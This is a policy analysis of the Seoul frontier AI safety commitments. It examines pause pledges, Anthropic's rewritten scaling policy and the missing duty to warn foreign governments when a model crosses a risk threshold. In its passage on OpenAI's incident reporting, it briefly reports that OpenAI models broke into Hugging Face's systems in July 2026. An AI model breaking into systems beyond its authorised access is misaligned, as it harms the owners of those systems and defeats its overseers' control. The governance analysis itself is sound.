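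Commitment IV is also hard to apply to OpenAI's thresholds, because they describe what a model can do and a filter does not change that. A developer with such thresholds cannot literally check whether its safeguards have brought the risk "below the threshold", so it needs another standard for how much risk may remain. OpenAI's standard is "sufficiently minimize" and Google's is "acceptable". Both are vaguer than the capability thresholds, even though they determine whether a model goes on sale.

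### Who makes the decision

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee can reverse the leadership's decision. Meta leaves the decision to a leadership team that it does not identify. xAI does not explain how it decides, but writes that the expected benefits of deploying a model may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark reveals. The Institute's comparison lists no outside body that must consent to any of these companies' decisions.

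These arrangements let a company's board overrule its executives, which is useful if the two disagree. They help less when everyone at the company has the same reason to want a release, and competitive pressure affects directors as well as engineers.

### How many companies say they would stop

In its December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, METR found that nine contain conditions for halting deployment if dangerous abilities emerge before the right safeguards are in place. Eight contain such conditions for halting development, though the two groups differ.

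| Conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Deployment and development | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

Commitment IV requires signatories, in the extreme, not to "develop or deploy" a model. Only six of the twenty signatories had published conditions for halting both development and deployment. Conditions for halting development matter because an unreleased model could be stolen, and the company may already be using it for research.

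METR's count does not measure how firm the conditions are. METR credits Google DeepMind with conditions for halting development, based on version 3.0 of its framework. Under version 3.1, the only condition on further development is adequate security, and Google may consider its security adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Meta says more bluntly that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. METR also made its count before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

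### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements for more capable models. The company wrote that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the pledge covered both development and deployment and remained in the policy through version 2.2. The pledge did not depend on what competitors did.

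Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this pledge. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to apply itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. For known weapons, for instance, it promises to keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as before. The industry-wide recommendation is more demanding, because it asks developers for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and says of the recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

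It still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
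- **Competitors are careful.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a single careless competitor is close behind. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is also its stated reason for the change. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

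Anthropic gave further reasons in the post announcing the new policy, saying that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

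Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be helping to coordinate safeguards by the time models became this capable, but found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose.

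Critics replied that a promise loses its value if a company can withdraw it when it becomes burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all AI companies' safety promises worthless. He also asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

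Anthropic's candour has some value, since a pledge that a company does not intend to keep misleads everyone who relies on it. But the old pledge was most useful in the circumstances that Anthropic now excludes. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by waiting, and its incentive to continue is strongest when a competitor is about to overtake it. The old policy had also worked in one respect, since Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop the filters it activated in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards without being certain that its models required them.

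### Does the new policy fit Commitment IV?

The new policy meets the part of Commitment IV that asks for explicit processes. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. If they justify proceeding largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. Anthropic must also publish its analysis of how competitors' models compare. These requirements are stricter than Google's, which treat competitors' models as one of several ordinary factors.

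In the final sentence of Commitment IV, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy" a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds, with no exception for competition. Under version 3.0, however, Anthropic could continue in that situation if it judged that the benefits justified the risks and that its own model added little to the danger. The company might reply that competitors' models count as a relevant risk factor. But it also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if their marginal contribution is small, so it has allowed for proceeding while the absolute risk is high.

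A better defence is that the preamble permits changes of approach as the science develops. Anthropic published its reasons on the day the policy took effect. They included the difficulty of telling whether a model has passed a threshold, which concerns the science, but also the political climate and the behaviour of competitors, which do not.

It is also unclear how much the preamble allows companies to change. If it covers only methods, such as tests and safeguards, a company cannot use it to drop the promise to stop. But the preamble refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which could include that promise, as long as the company still manages its risks effectively. The narrower reading seems more natural, because otherwise a signatory could cancel any commitment by publishing an explanation. On that reading, version 3.0 falls short of Commitment IV, although Anthropic said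 in February that the competitive situation it feared had not yet arisen. Because no body exists to interpret the text, Anthropic can adopt the broader reading without being overruled.

### A pause that no rule required

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it saw fit, even when its policy did not require a pause. It used that freedom on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It said it would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect its model weights. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones.

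The pause came less than three weeks after Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, but the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as a proactive step and not a response to a safety or security risk. It was therefore not the halt that Commitment IV describes. In the essay announcing these steps, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development in general "infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

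Amodei said that the delays had been costly, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. A company can evidently slow down without investors immediately penalizing it. The episode is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a pause meant losing its position to a competitor. A company that pauses voluntarily also chooses when to start, when to stop and how much to explain, whereas a published condition at least gives outsiders something to check.

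### No step for telling anyone

Commitment IV requires companies to set out "explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold. It specifies when they may continue and when they must stop, but leaves them to decide whether those processes include notifying anyone. In October 2023, the UK government had suggested a notification at this point. Under the Seoul text, a company can find that a model has crossed a threshold, add safeguards, judge them adequate and release the model without telling any government, and still comply with Commitment IV. Commitment VII covers sharing information with trusted actors, but it sets no deadline and does not tie the sharing to a model crossing a threshold.

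This matters most when the developer decides to stop developing a model. A released model comes with some public information, and outsiders can test it. A model shelved during training may leave no public trace, even though its developer has judged it too dangerous to release. Its weights may still exist, and somebody could steal them. If one company has reached a dangerous capability, others may soon reach it too, possibly in countries whose governments have heard nothing about it.

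## Whom the Seoul text tells developers to inform

Four of the eight Seoul commitments and one phrase in the preamble concern information exchange between developers and outsiders. None mentions foreign governments as such. Developers make their firmest promise to the public and a weaker one to their home governments. Other governments have to rely on general terms such as "trusted actors".

Commitments I and II mostly bring information into the company. In the text that AGORA reproduces, Commitment I mentions evaluations by independent testers, home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". Whoever runs a test sees the result, so a government that takes part may learn of a dangerous capability early. A foreign AI safety institute could be one of the "other bodies" if the home government approved of it. A developer could also invite one on its own initiative, since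 the clause only gives examples. An official who gave input on thresholds under Commitment II would know where a threshold lies, but not whether a model had crossed it.

The preamble lists "to work toward information sharing" among the best practices that the companies promise to implement, but it does not specify what they should share or with whom. An older version, the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), specified sharing "among companies and governments" that would cover "dangerous or emergent capabilities". The companies would also engage with "governments, including the U.S. government", which implies that other governments counted too.

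The Seoul preamble repeats all eight headings of the American list in the same order and shortens several of them, so the missing words may have been cut only for brevity. Companies that had accepted the American list also intended it to remain in effect until regulations covered substantially the same issues. But even that list only required them to "work toward" sharing.

### What the public learns

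Under Commitment VII, companies "will" provide public transparency on their implementation of the first six commitments. Foreign governments can read whatever the companies publish, so they benefit indirectly from this promise. It is less clear whether "implementation" includes a particular test result. Commitment II includes assessing whether a model has breached a threshold, so the promise arguably covers a finding that one has. A company could reply that publishing a description of how it tests its models is enough.

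A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information, "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The grammar leaves it unclear whether the quoted phrase applies to both of these two exceptions. If it does, the company has to weigh the added risk against the value of telling the public; otherwise, even a slight increase in risk is enough to justify withholding.

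On either reading, the exceptions matter most for the findings that a foreign government would most want to see. If a company reports which steps in making a pathogen its model explained well, the report could help someone make one. News that such a model exists may attract people who want to steal it, and competitors learn from it what the company is developing. Reassuring test results raise neither problem, so a company has no comparable reason to withhold them.

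The promise also covers only frontier models. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The company pointed out that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This argument fits the Seoul definition fairly well, so a developer's second-best model can fall outside the commitments because its best one is more capable, even if both are dangerous.

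Under Commitment VIII, companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in their assessments. The outsiders it lists include "governments", without the qualifier "home", so a developer should mention a foreign institute that tests its models. But the words "if at all" allow a company that involves nobody to comply by saying so. The commitment covers how assessments are done, not their results.

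### Trusted actors and the home government

Under the second sentence of Commitment VII, when developers cannot publish more detailed information, they "should still share" it with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". Each part of this wording slightly weakens the commitment.

The Seoul text does not define "should". The IETF's *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, which many engineers follow when they write internet standards, treats it as a recommendation that someone may have valid reasons to ignore in particular circumstances. In its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, the US State Department recommends "should" for texts that create no legal obligation. It advises against "undertake" and "agree", and against "will", which readers may take as binding.

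That guidance concerns documents between governments, and the Seoul text is explicitly voluntary. But the text uses "undertake" and "will" for its main promises and only "should" for sharing with trusted actors. The promise to inform the public is therefore stronger than the promise to inform the home government, even though the latter is meant to receive more sensitive information.

The word "including" leaves the list of trusted actors open. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, reads it the same way, paraphrasing the clause as "'trusted actors,' such as a home government". A developer may therefore choose to trust the government of Japan or Brazil and tell it everything, or choose a private testing company and tell no government, provided it considers this appropriate. The comma before "as appropriate" suggests that the phrase qualifies the whole act of sharing, including whether to share.

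A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, regardless of where it trains the model or where people use it. Mistral AI's home government is France's, not the European Union, because the definition refers to a country. "Appointed body" presumably means an agency chosen by the home government, such as an AI safety institute.

A month before the summit, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a better basis for deciding whom to trust with sensitive information. They argued that a government recipient needs the ability to keep the information secure, the technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. Their criteria do not include being the developer's home government. A well-staffed foreign institute could meet more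 of these criteria than a home government with no testers, although it would usually lack authority over the developer. Even so, the only national bodies they named as key recipients were American and British.

### The six parts of a notification duty

A duty to notify must specify who must inform whom, about what event, with what content, by when, and under what confidentiality terms. The 1986 *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* addresses all of these, so it is a useful comparison.

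| Part of the duty | Seoul commitments | Nuclear accident convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who informs | The developer | The state responsible for the facility or activity, or with jurisdiction over whoever runs it |
| About what event | Not specified | An accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another state |
| Whom | Trusted actors, including the home government or an appointed body, as appropriate | States that are or may be physically affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
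| With what content | "More detailed information" that the developer cannot publish | The accident's nature, time and location, then its cause, the release and protective measures |
| By when | Not specified | "Forthwith" for the notice and "promptly" for the details |
| Under what confidentiality | Implied, but with no rules for the recipient | Recipients may use the details freely unless the notifying state provides them in confidence |

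The most serious gap in Commitment VII is that it names no event that triggers notice. Without one, a deadline such as "within three days" would have no starting point. The obvious trigger is a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, but the clause omits it, so even the home government has no right to prompt notice. A company could tell its home government about a crossing a year later and still say that it had shared the information as appropriate.

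The lack of rules on confidentiality particularly affects foreign governments. If a developer tells its home government about a dangerous model, the Seoul text does not specify whether that government may warn others. A cautious official might keep the information secret because the company had treated it as unpublishable, and the company might share less if it expected the official to pass it on.

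The nuclear convention also establishes whom to contact in each member state, which the Seoul text leaves each developer to work out. Every member state names a contact point that must be available at all times, and the Agency keeps the list. Under the Seoul text, a developer that wanted to warn forty governments about a model would first have to find out which office in each should receive the warning and could protect it.

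The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear accident happens at a particular time and other countries can detect the radiation with their own instruments, while a company's staff decide from test results whether a model has crossed a threshold. The convention also places the duty on states, which need their own ways of learning about an accident from whoever runs the plant. For accidents outside the convention's definition, states "may" notify each other, and the Seoul commitments leave developers much the same freedom towards foreign governments.

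### An American developer and a dangerous model

Suppose a developer based in California is testing an unreleased model. The developer finds that the model could help an expert design a new pathogen, which crosses the company's highest biological threshold. Its security team is confident that nobody has stolen the weights.

Under Commitment I, the company should have considered outside evaluations, as appropriate, before the finding. The American government's AI testers might already know the result if the company had asked them to take part, but no outsider would know if it had decided its own staff were better placed to run the tests. American officials may also have commented on the threshold when the company wrote it, which would help them understand the news if it reached them.

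The company then follows its process under Commitment IV and judges that no safeguard would be good enough. It stops developing the model and stores the weights, which fulfills the most demanding promise in the Seoul text.

Under Commitment VII, the company considers whether to publish the finding. Its biologists worry that even a short description would show hostile experts what is possible, and its lawyers say an announcement would reveal the company's progress to competitors. It decides to publish nothing about the model. It should still share the details with trusted actors, so it briefs a private biosecurity organisation that helped with the tests. It also plans to brief the American government after it finishes a full report, which takes five months. The company has already explained that outside experts sometimes test its models, and this is enough for Commitment VIII.

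The Japanese government learns nothing during those five months and is not entitled to be told anything afterwards. The commitments allowed the company to inform Japan on the first day but did not require it to. If someone steals the weights in the second month, Japanese health officials will have had no reason to prepare for the kind of attack the model could assist.

When the companies made the commitments, an executive order by President Biden partly filled this gap for the American government. According to Kolt and colleagues, it required developers to report red-team test results to the government, initially for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order made no difference to Japan, because the reports went to Washington.

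### A Chinese developer

If the developer's headquarters were in Beijing, China would be the home government and the United States, like Japan, would be a foreign government. The developer could treat American testers as trusted actors, but it would not have to tell them about the model or explain why it had left them out.

American officials would also be unable to look up which biological threshold a Chinese signatory had set, because none of the three had a safety framework on METR's December 2025 list. A Chinese official could at least read an American developer's definition of its threshold and watch for signs that a model was approaching it.

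### A laboratory in London with an American parent

The definition of home government is harder to apply when a laboratory and its parent company are in different countries. According to TIME, Google DeepMind still has its headquarters in London, although Google has owned it since 2014. The Seoul text lists this signatory as "Google", while the UK government's press release from the same day lists it as "Google / Google DeepMind".

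The home government is American if the "organisation" is Google, and British if Google DeepMind counts as an organisation in its own right. The first reading fits the list in the commitments better, but it would make the British government a foreign government even if staff in London found that a model had crossed a threshold. That would be odd, because British police might have to respond if somebody stole the weights from the London office.

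Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 gave British politicians a reason to care about these clauses. Google published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added more detailed results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google mentioned external testers without naming them.

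In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, because a Google executive had explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental". They also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports, and for the company to name the government agencies and other outsiders that had tested each model and say when. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that the British AI Security Institute had tested the model. But it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

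The text only partly supports the parliamentarians. The preamble includes a promise to "publicly report" what models can do, and Google was slow to publish its report. But the commitments set no deadline for such a report and do not define deployment. Commitment VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders take part, which may or may not mean naming them. Meeting the letter's requests would make the commitments easier to check, but those requests go beyond what Google had promised.

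The British government was also cautious when asked in July whether Google had complied. The minister Feryal Clark said that "we expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She added that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers, including Google DeepMind.

### Belfield's proposal for sharing before training

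In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, University of Cambridge researcher Belfield (2025) tried to make Commitment VII more specific. He combined it with the promise in Commitment I to assess risks, as appropriate, before and during training. He argued that without early warning, governments would first learn of a powerful model from a company's blog post and might react too late or too harshly. With early warning, testers could reserve time and cybersecurity agencies could prepare.

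He listed eight kinds of information that a company could share before it starts a large training run. Four describe the run itself:

- its expected start and end dates
- the amount of computation it will use
- the training data, including whether it contains biological sequences
- the capabilities the company expects, and whether they will approach a threshold

The other four concern how the company will manage the run. It could explain how it will monitor the model's abilities and risks during training, where the computing clusters are and who owns them, and how it protects its sites, staff and networks. It could also say who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

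The first four items allow outsiders to check a company's forecast using scaling laws, which are fairly regular relationships between a model's performance and the amounts of data and computation used to train it. If a company announced an enormous training run but predicted only a modestly capable model, a government could ask why. Companies already have this planning information, so Belfield expects the extra work to be small.

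Belfield takes commercial secrecy seriously but does not think it always justifies withholding information. Companies may fear that training dates reveal their release plans, or that the amount of computation reveals their costs. Some also regard their training data as a trade secret, although critics allege that openness would expose their use of copyrighted material. Belfield reads Commitment VII as requiring a company to weigh the sensitivity of such information against the benefit of publishing it. A company that decides against publication can still tell trusted actors. He adds that telling the public or a government should not raise competition-law concerns, which are more likely when competitors share secrets privately.

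For five of the eight items, however, Belfield concludes only that the costs and benefits "must be weighed against one another". That leaves the decision to the company, which has an interest in the outcome. He is more definite about security, saying that the public should learn only enough to know that the protection is adequate, while trusted actors should receive the details. Testing arrangements could be public, since companies usually describe them after training anyway.

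Belfield's proposal supplies several of the missing parts of a notification duty. The start of a training run is a recognisable event, the list specifies what to share, and the information is due before training begins. But the company would mainly be sharing a forecast. Belfield acknowledges that training can produce surprises, and his list includes the company's plan for noticing them, but not a step for reporting them when they happen. In the California example, the government might have received a prediction that the model would stay below the threshold, but no correction when the model crossed it.

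Belfield also treats the home government as the main trusted recipient, repeatedly referring to "trusted actors such as home governments" when he discusses information that is too risky to publish. One of his reasons is that governments want to know about dangerous or secret training runs within their own borders. That is a good reason to tell the home government, but most of the benefits he describes do not depend on where the developer is. A Japanese cybersecurity agency could use an early warning about an American model just as well as an American agency could.

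*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a system that comes closer to reporting actual findings. A central coordinator would receive evidence of capabilities that could cause serious harm or help with defence, and would pass the important reports to those able to respond. This could give them as much time as possible, but the system is designed for sharing among developers, other private organisations and US government agencies. Governments elsewhere would still depend on one of those recipients to warn them.

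## What companies' own policies say about informing governments

The Seoul text leaves developers to decide which governments to inform, about what, and how soon. A company could answer these questions in its own safety framework, and a few have partly done so. Anthropic promised in 2025 to notify the American government when a model needed stronger protection, but its current policy does not include that promise. Google still aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" in some dangerous cases, and OpenAI has a procedure for reporting incidents when the law requires it. None of the three companies commits to telling a foreign government that a model has crossed a threshold.

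METR's December 2025 comparison sorts the contents of twelve frameworks into nine common elements, none of which is notifying a government. The closest is accountability, which METR defines as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. All twelve frameworks include it, but oversight can mean a board committee or an outside reviewer, so METR's count does not show whether a company would inform a government.

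### Anthropic's promise to the American government

Anthropic said in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than the ASL-2 standard. ASL-2 was the default set of safeguards for all its models, including training them to refuse harmful requests, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. A model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons would have needed the stricter ASL-3 standard.

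Anthropic's promise to notify the American government applied even without proof that a model was dangerous, because Anthropic defined ASL-3 as the level required when it could not certify a model as suitable for ASL-2. It would still have had to give notice if it applied ASL-3 protections, judged them adequate and released the model.

"Will notify" is also firmer than the Seoul clause on trusted actors, which uses "should" and "as appropriate". But Anthropic did not specify what the notice would contain or when it would send it, so a single sentence sent several months later would have kept the promise. Outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had notified anyone, because it did not commit to telling the public.

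Anthropic normally published summaries of its tests when it deployed a model. A footnote in its policy said that if it continued training a model or gave it only a limited release, it would "likely" share the evaluation details with a US government entity instead. This partly closed the gap that the Seoul text leaves for unreleased models, but only for the US government.

Version 2.2 would have required the Californian developer in the earlier example, which shelved a model that could help design a pathogen, to notify the US government at some point, but not the Japanese government.

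### The promise disappears

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains no promise to notify any government. Version 2.2 contained one, in a section called "Transparency and External Input". Anthropic most likely removed it in February 2026 with version 3.0, the rewrite that also removed the pledge to pause. The contents list for version 3.0 does not include that section, and the log of later changes does not mention the promise.

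The loss of the pause pledge drew wide criticism, but this change was easier to miss. GovAI's detailed analysis of version 3.0 does not mention it. Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite, that a company that pauses alone may fall behind a careless competitor, does not explain the change well, because a company gives up very little by notifying an official. GovAI thought Anthropic could have made more undemanding promises of this kind, such as requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain level of capability.

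A better explanation may be that new laws made a voluntary notice look redundant. According to GovAI, Anthropic now covers its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. American officials may therefore have lost little, since a company cannot drop a legal duty by revising its own policy.

Anthropic now relies mainly on public reporting. In each risk report, it discusses whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds in its policy. It also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This is an improvement for foreign governments in one respect, because an official in Tokyo can read a public report on the same day as an official in Washington.

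The 30-day promise covers only two kinds of risk: automated AI research, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The regular risk reports have the same limit for internal models, so neither applies to an internal model whose main danger is help with biological weapons. If the Californian developer had adopted version 3.4, it could have shelved its pathogen model without publishing anything or notifying anyone. The American government would then have been worse off than under version 2.2, and the Japanese government would have been no better off.

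Anthropic may also redact its reports to comply with export controls or national security restrictions. It promises to note each redaction and, where it can, briefly give the reason. A foreign official might therefore learn that the company had removed something important, but not what it was.

Private reviewers have a stronger claim to this information than any government does. When a report covers the most capable models and has significant redactions, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete version within a week of the company's board receiving the report. But reviewers must keep national security matters confidential, so they could not share these with a foreign government.

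The new policy mostly refers to governments as "policymakers". If a model reaches the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to an attack, write recommendations for detecting and responding to one, and share this work with policymakers. The policy does not say these must be American, so Japanese health officials could receive the advice. It would help them prepare, but Anthropic could share it without revealing that a model had crossed the threshold.

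### Google keeps its clause

METR's comparison used version 3.0 of Google's framework, in which Google already aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" of an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This aim remains in section 5.2 of version 3.1, and Google's list of changes for that version does not mention it.

The clause applies only if Google judges that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Sharing the information must also help make frontier AI safer. Even then, Google only "aims" to share it and sets no deadline.

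The word "unmitigated" excludes most ordinary threshold crossings. Suppose a Google model reaches the critical level for biological weapons, and Google adds filters that it considers adequate. Google can then release the model without informing any government, because it has mitigated the risk. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would have had to notify the American government about a similar model because the model needed those protections.

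Google might not tell anyone about a shelved model either. If it had stored the weights securely, it could reasonably conclude that the model posed no material risk to the public. That conclusion would change if somebody stole the weights, but by then a foreign government would have lost time to prepare.

The clause also leaves out Google's Tracked Capability Levels, which concern less severe harms.

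Google is more specific than Anthropic was about what it would share, which may include the model's relevant characteristics, the design and results of the tests, and Google's plans for reducing the risk. Any sharing is subject to confidentiality, security and the protection of proprietary information, which at least shows that Google has considered how a government would handle the material.

The clause does not restrict "appropriate government authorities" to the United States, so Google could inform the British or Japanese government, but it could also decide that only American authorities were appropriate. Elsewhere in the framework, Google writes that it "may engage" governments to inform its own practices, but that passage is about getting advice and does not promise them any warning.

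### OpenAI reports incidents

The section on transparency and external participation in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains no promise to notify a government. The company promises to publish test results for major deployments, with redactions where necessary. It will also work with outside testers if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available.

The framework does give the American government a role in nuclear and radiological risks, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified. If a model could meaningfully help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat, OpenAI's potential response is to strengthen its safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors". OpenAI could hardly consult them without revealing what the model can do, so for these risks the framework comes close to providing for notice, though only to the company's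 home government.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in places such as California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff investigate safety incidents and check whether any law requires the company to report them. If a law does, OpenAI gathers the relevant information to report to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". These can include foreign authorities, because the framework also covers OpenAI's duties under European law.

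The incident procedure would not require OpenAI to report that a model had crossed a capability threshold unless a law treated the crossing as an incident. OpenAI concluded from tests and other evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level, and such a conclusion is not in itself an incident. An event like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, might well be reportable.

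OpenAI also considers whether other "external outreach is advisable, including under any voluntary commitments". Those commitments could include the Seoul commitments, but these would not settle whether outreach is advisable.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. But it announced its August rewrite only after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

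### The promises compared

| Policy | Event | Recipient | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | A model needs stronger protection than ASL-2 | "A relevant U.S. Government entity" | "Will notify" | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | An internal model poses much greater risks of certain kinds than those already analysed | The public | "Will publish" | 30 days |
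| Google, version 3.1 | A model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | "Appropriate government authorities" | "Aim to share" | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | A major deployment | The public | "Will release" | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | An incident that the law makes reportable | "Appropriate authorities" | "Will gather relevant information" for reporting | Set by law |

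Anthropic's old clause and Google's current one would together supply most parts of a notification duty. Anthropic named a recipient, used firm wording and chose a trigger that applied regardless of its safeguards. Google describes what it might share and under what conditions. But neither company set a deadline for informing governments, and the only deadlines in the table are for a public report and for reports that the law already requires.

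### The other American signatories

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had a clause for emergencies in the version of its framework that METR compared. The company said that it may notify law enforcement of an imminent threat. "May" leaves the decision to xAI, and the clause concerns a different kind of event. Police need to know if someone appears to be planning an attack with a model's help. But a model can be able to assist an attack for months before anyone tries to use it that way, and during that time there may be no imminent threat to report.

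In the passages METR quotes, Meta and Amazon respond to a model crossing a capability threshold with measures that concern the model itself, such as stopping its development or adding safeguards. METR's count doesn't show whether either company, or Microsoft, would also inform a government, because a company gets the same mark for accountability whether or not its policy includes such notice.

### Signatories outside the United States

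The count leaves the same question open for Naver, G42 and Cohere, the only signatories among METR's twelve that are based outside the United States. The American government is foreign to all three, so a promise to inform only the home government would not cover it.

METR's twelve frameworks do not include Samsung's, which covers AI on its devices. Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories, among them Zhipu.ai, had no listed framework in which they could promise to notify anyone, including their home governments.

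Foreign officials can at least read Google's clause and ask the company whom it considers an appropriate authority, but with Zhipu.ai or Mistral AI, they would first have to ask whether the company has a procedure.

### What companies may share without promising it

A company may inform foreign governments even if its policy does not promise to. Companies already deal with officials in ways their policies do not require. In August, for example, OpenAI promised to test Astra with government agencies. In a proposal for federal regulation, OpenAI wrote that frontier developers had already formed partnerships with the American government's testing centre. OpenAI also draws, where appropriate, on feedback from the American government, the European Commission and other government agencies when it identifies risks.

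These contacts make private sharing plausible, but they do not show that any company has told a foreign government that a model crossed a capability threshold. A government can advise on general risks without seeing a particular model's results. A confidential briefing may leave no public record, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that no briefing took place.

OpenAI has also told the public more than its framework required. The company had promised to publish test results for major deployments, but in August, before releasing Astra, it disclosed that the model might have reached the Critical level. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model being held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. Foreign governments could read both statements.

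A written promise would be useful to a foreign government even if companies already share information privately. An official who knows that a company must report an event can ask why no report has arrived. An informal arrangement may depend on a few people who know each other, and it can end without anyone outside noticing. If Anthropic had not published its clause on notifying the American government, readers could not see that the company later removed it.

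OpenAI's federal proposal also points to an indirect route. The company lists the ability to "coordinate with international partners" among the American government's strengths. A developer could tell the US government about a dangerous model and let it decide which other governments to inform. The developer would not have to choose among foreign governments, but whether an official in Tokyo learned about the model would depend on decisions by both the developer and the United States.

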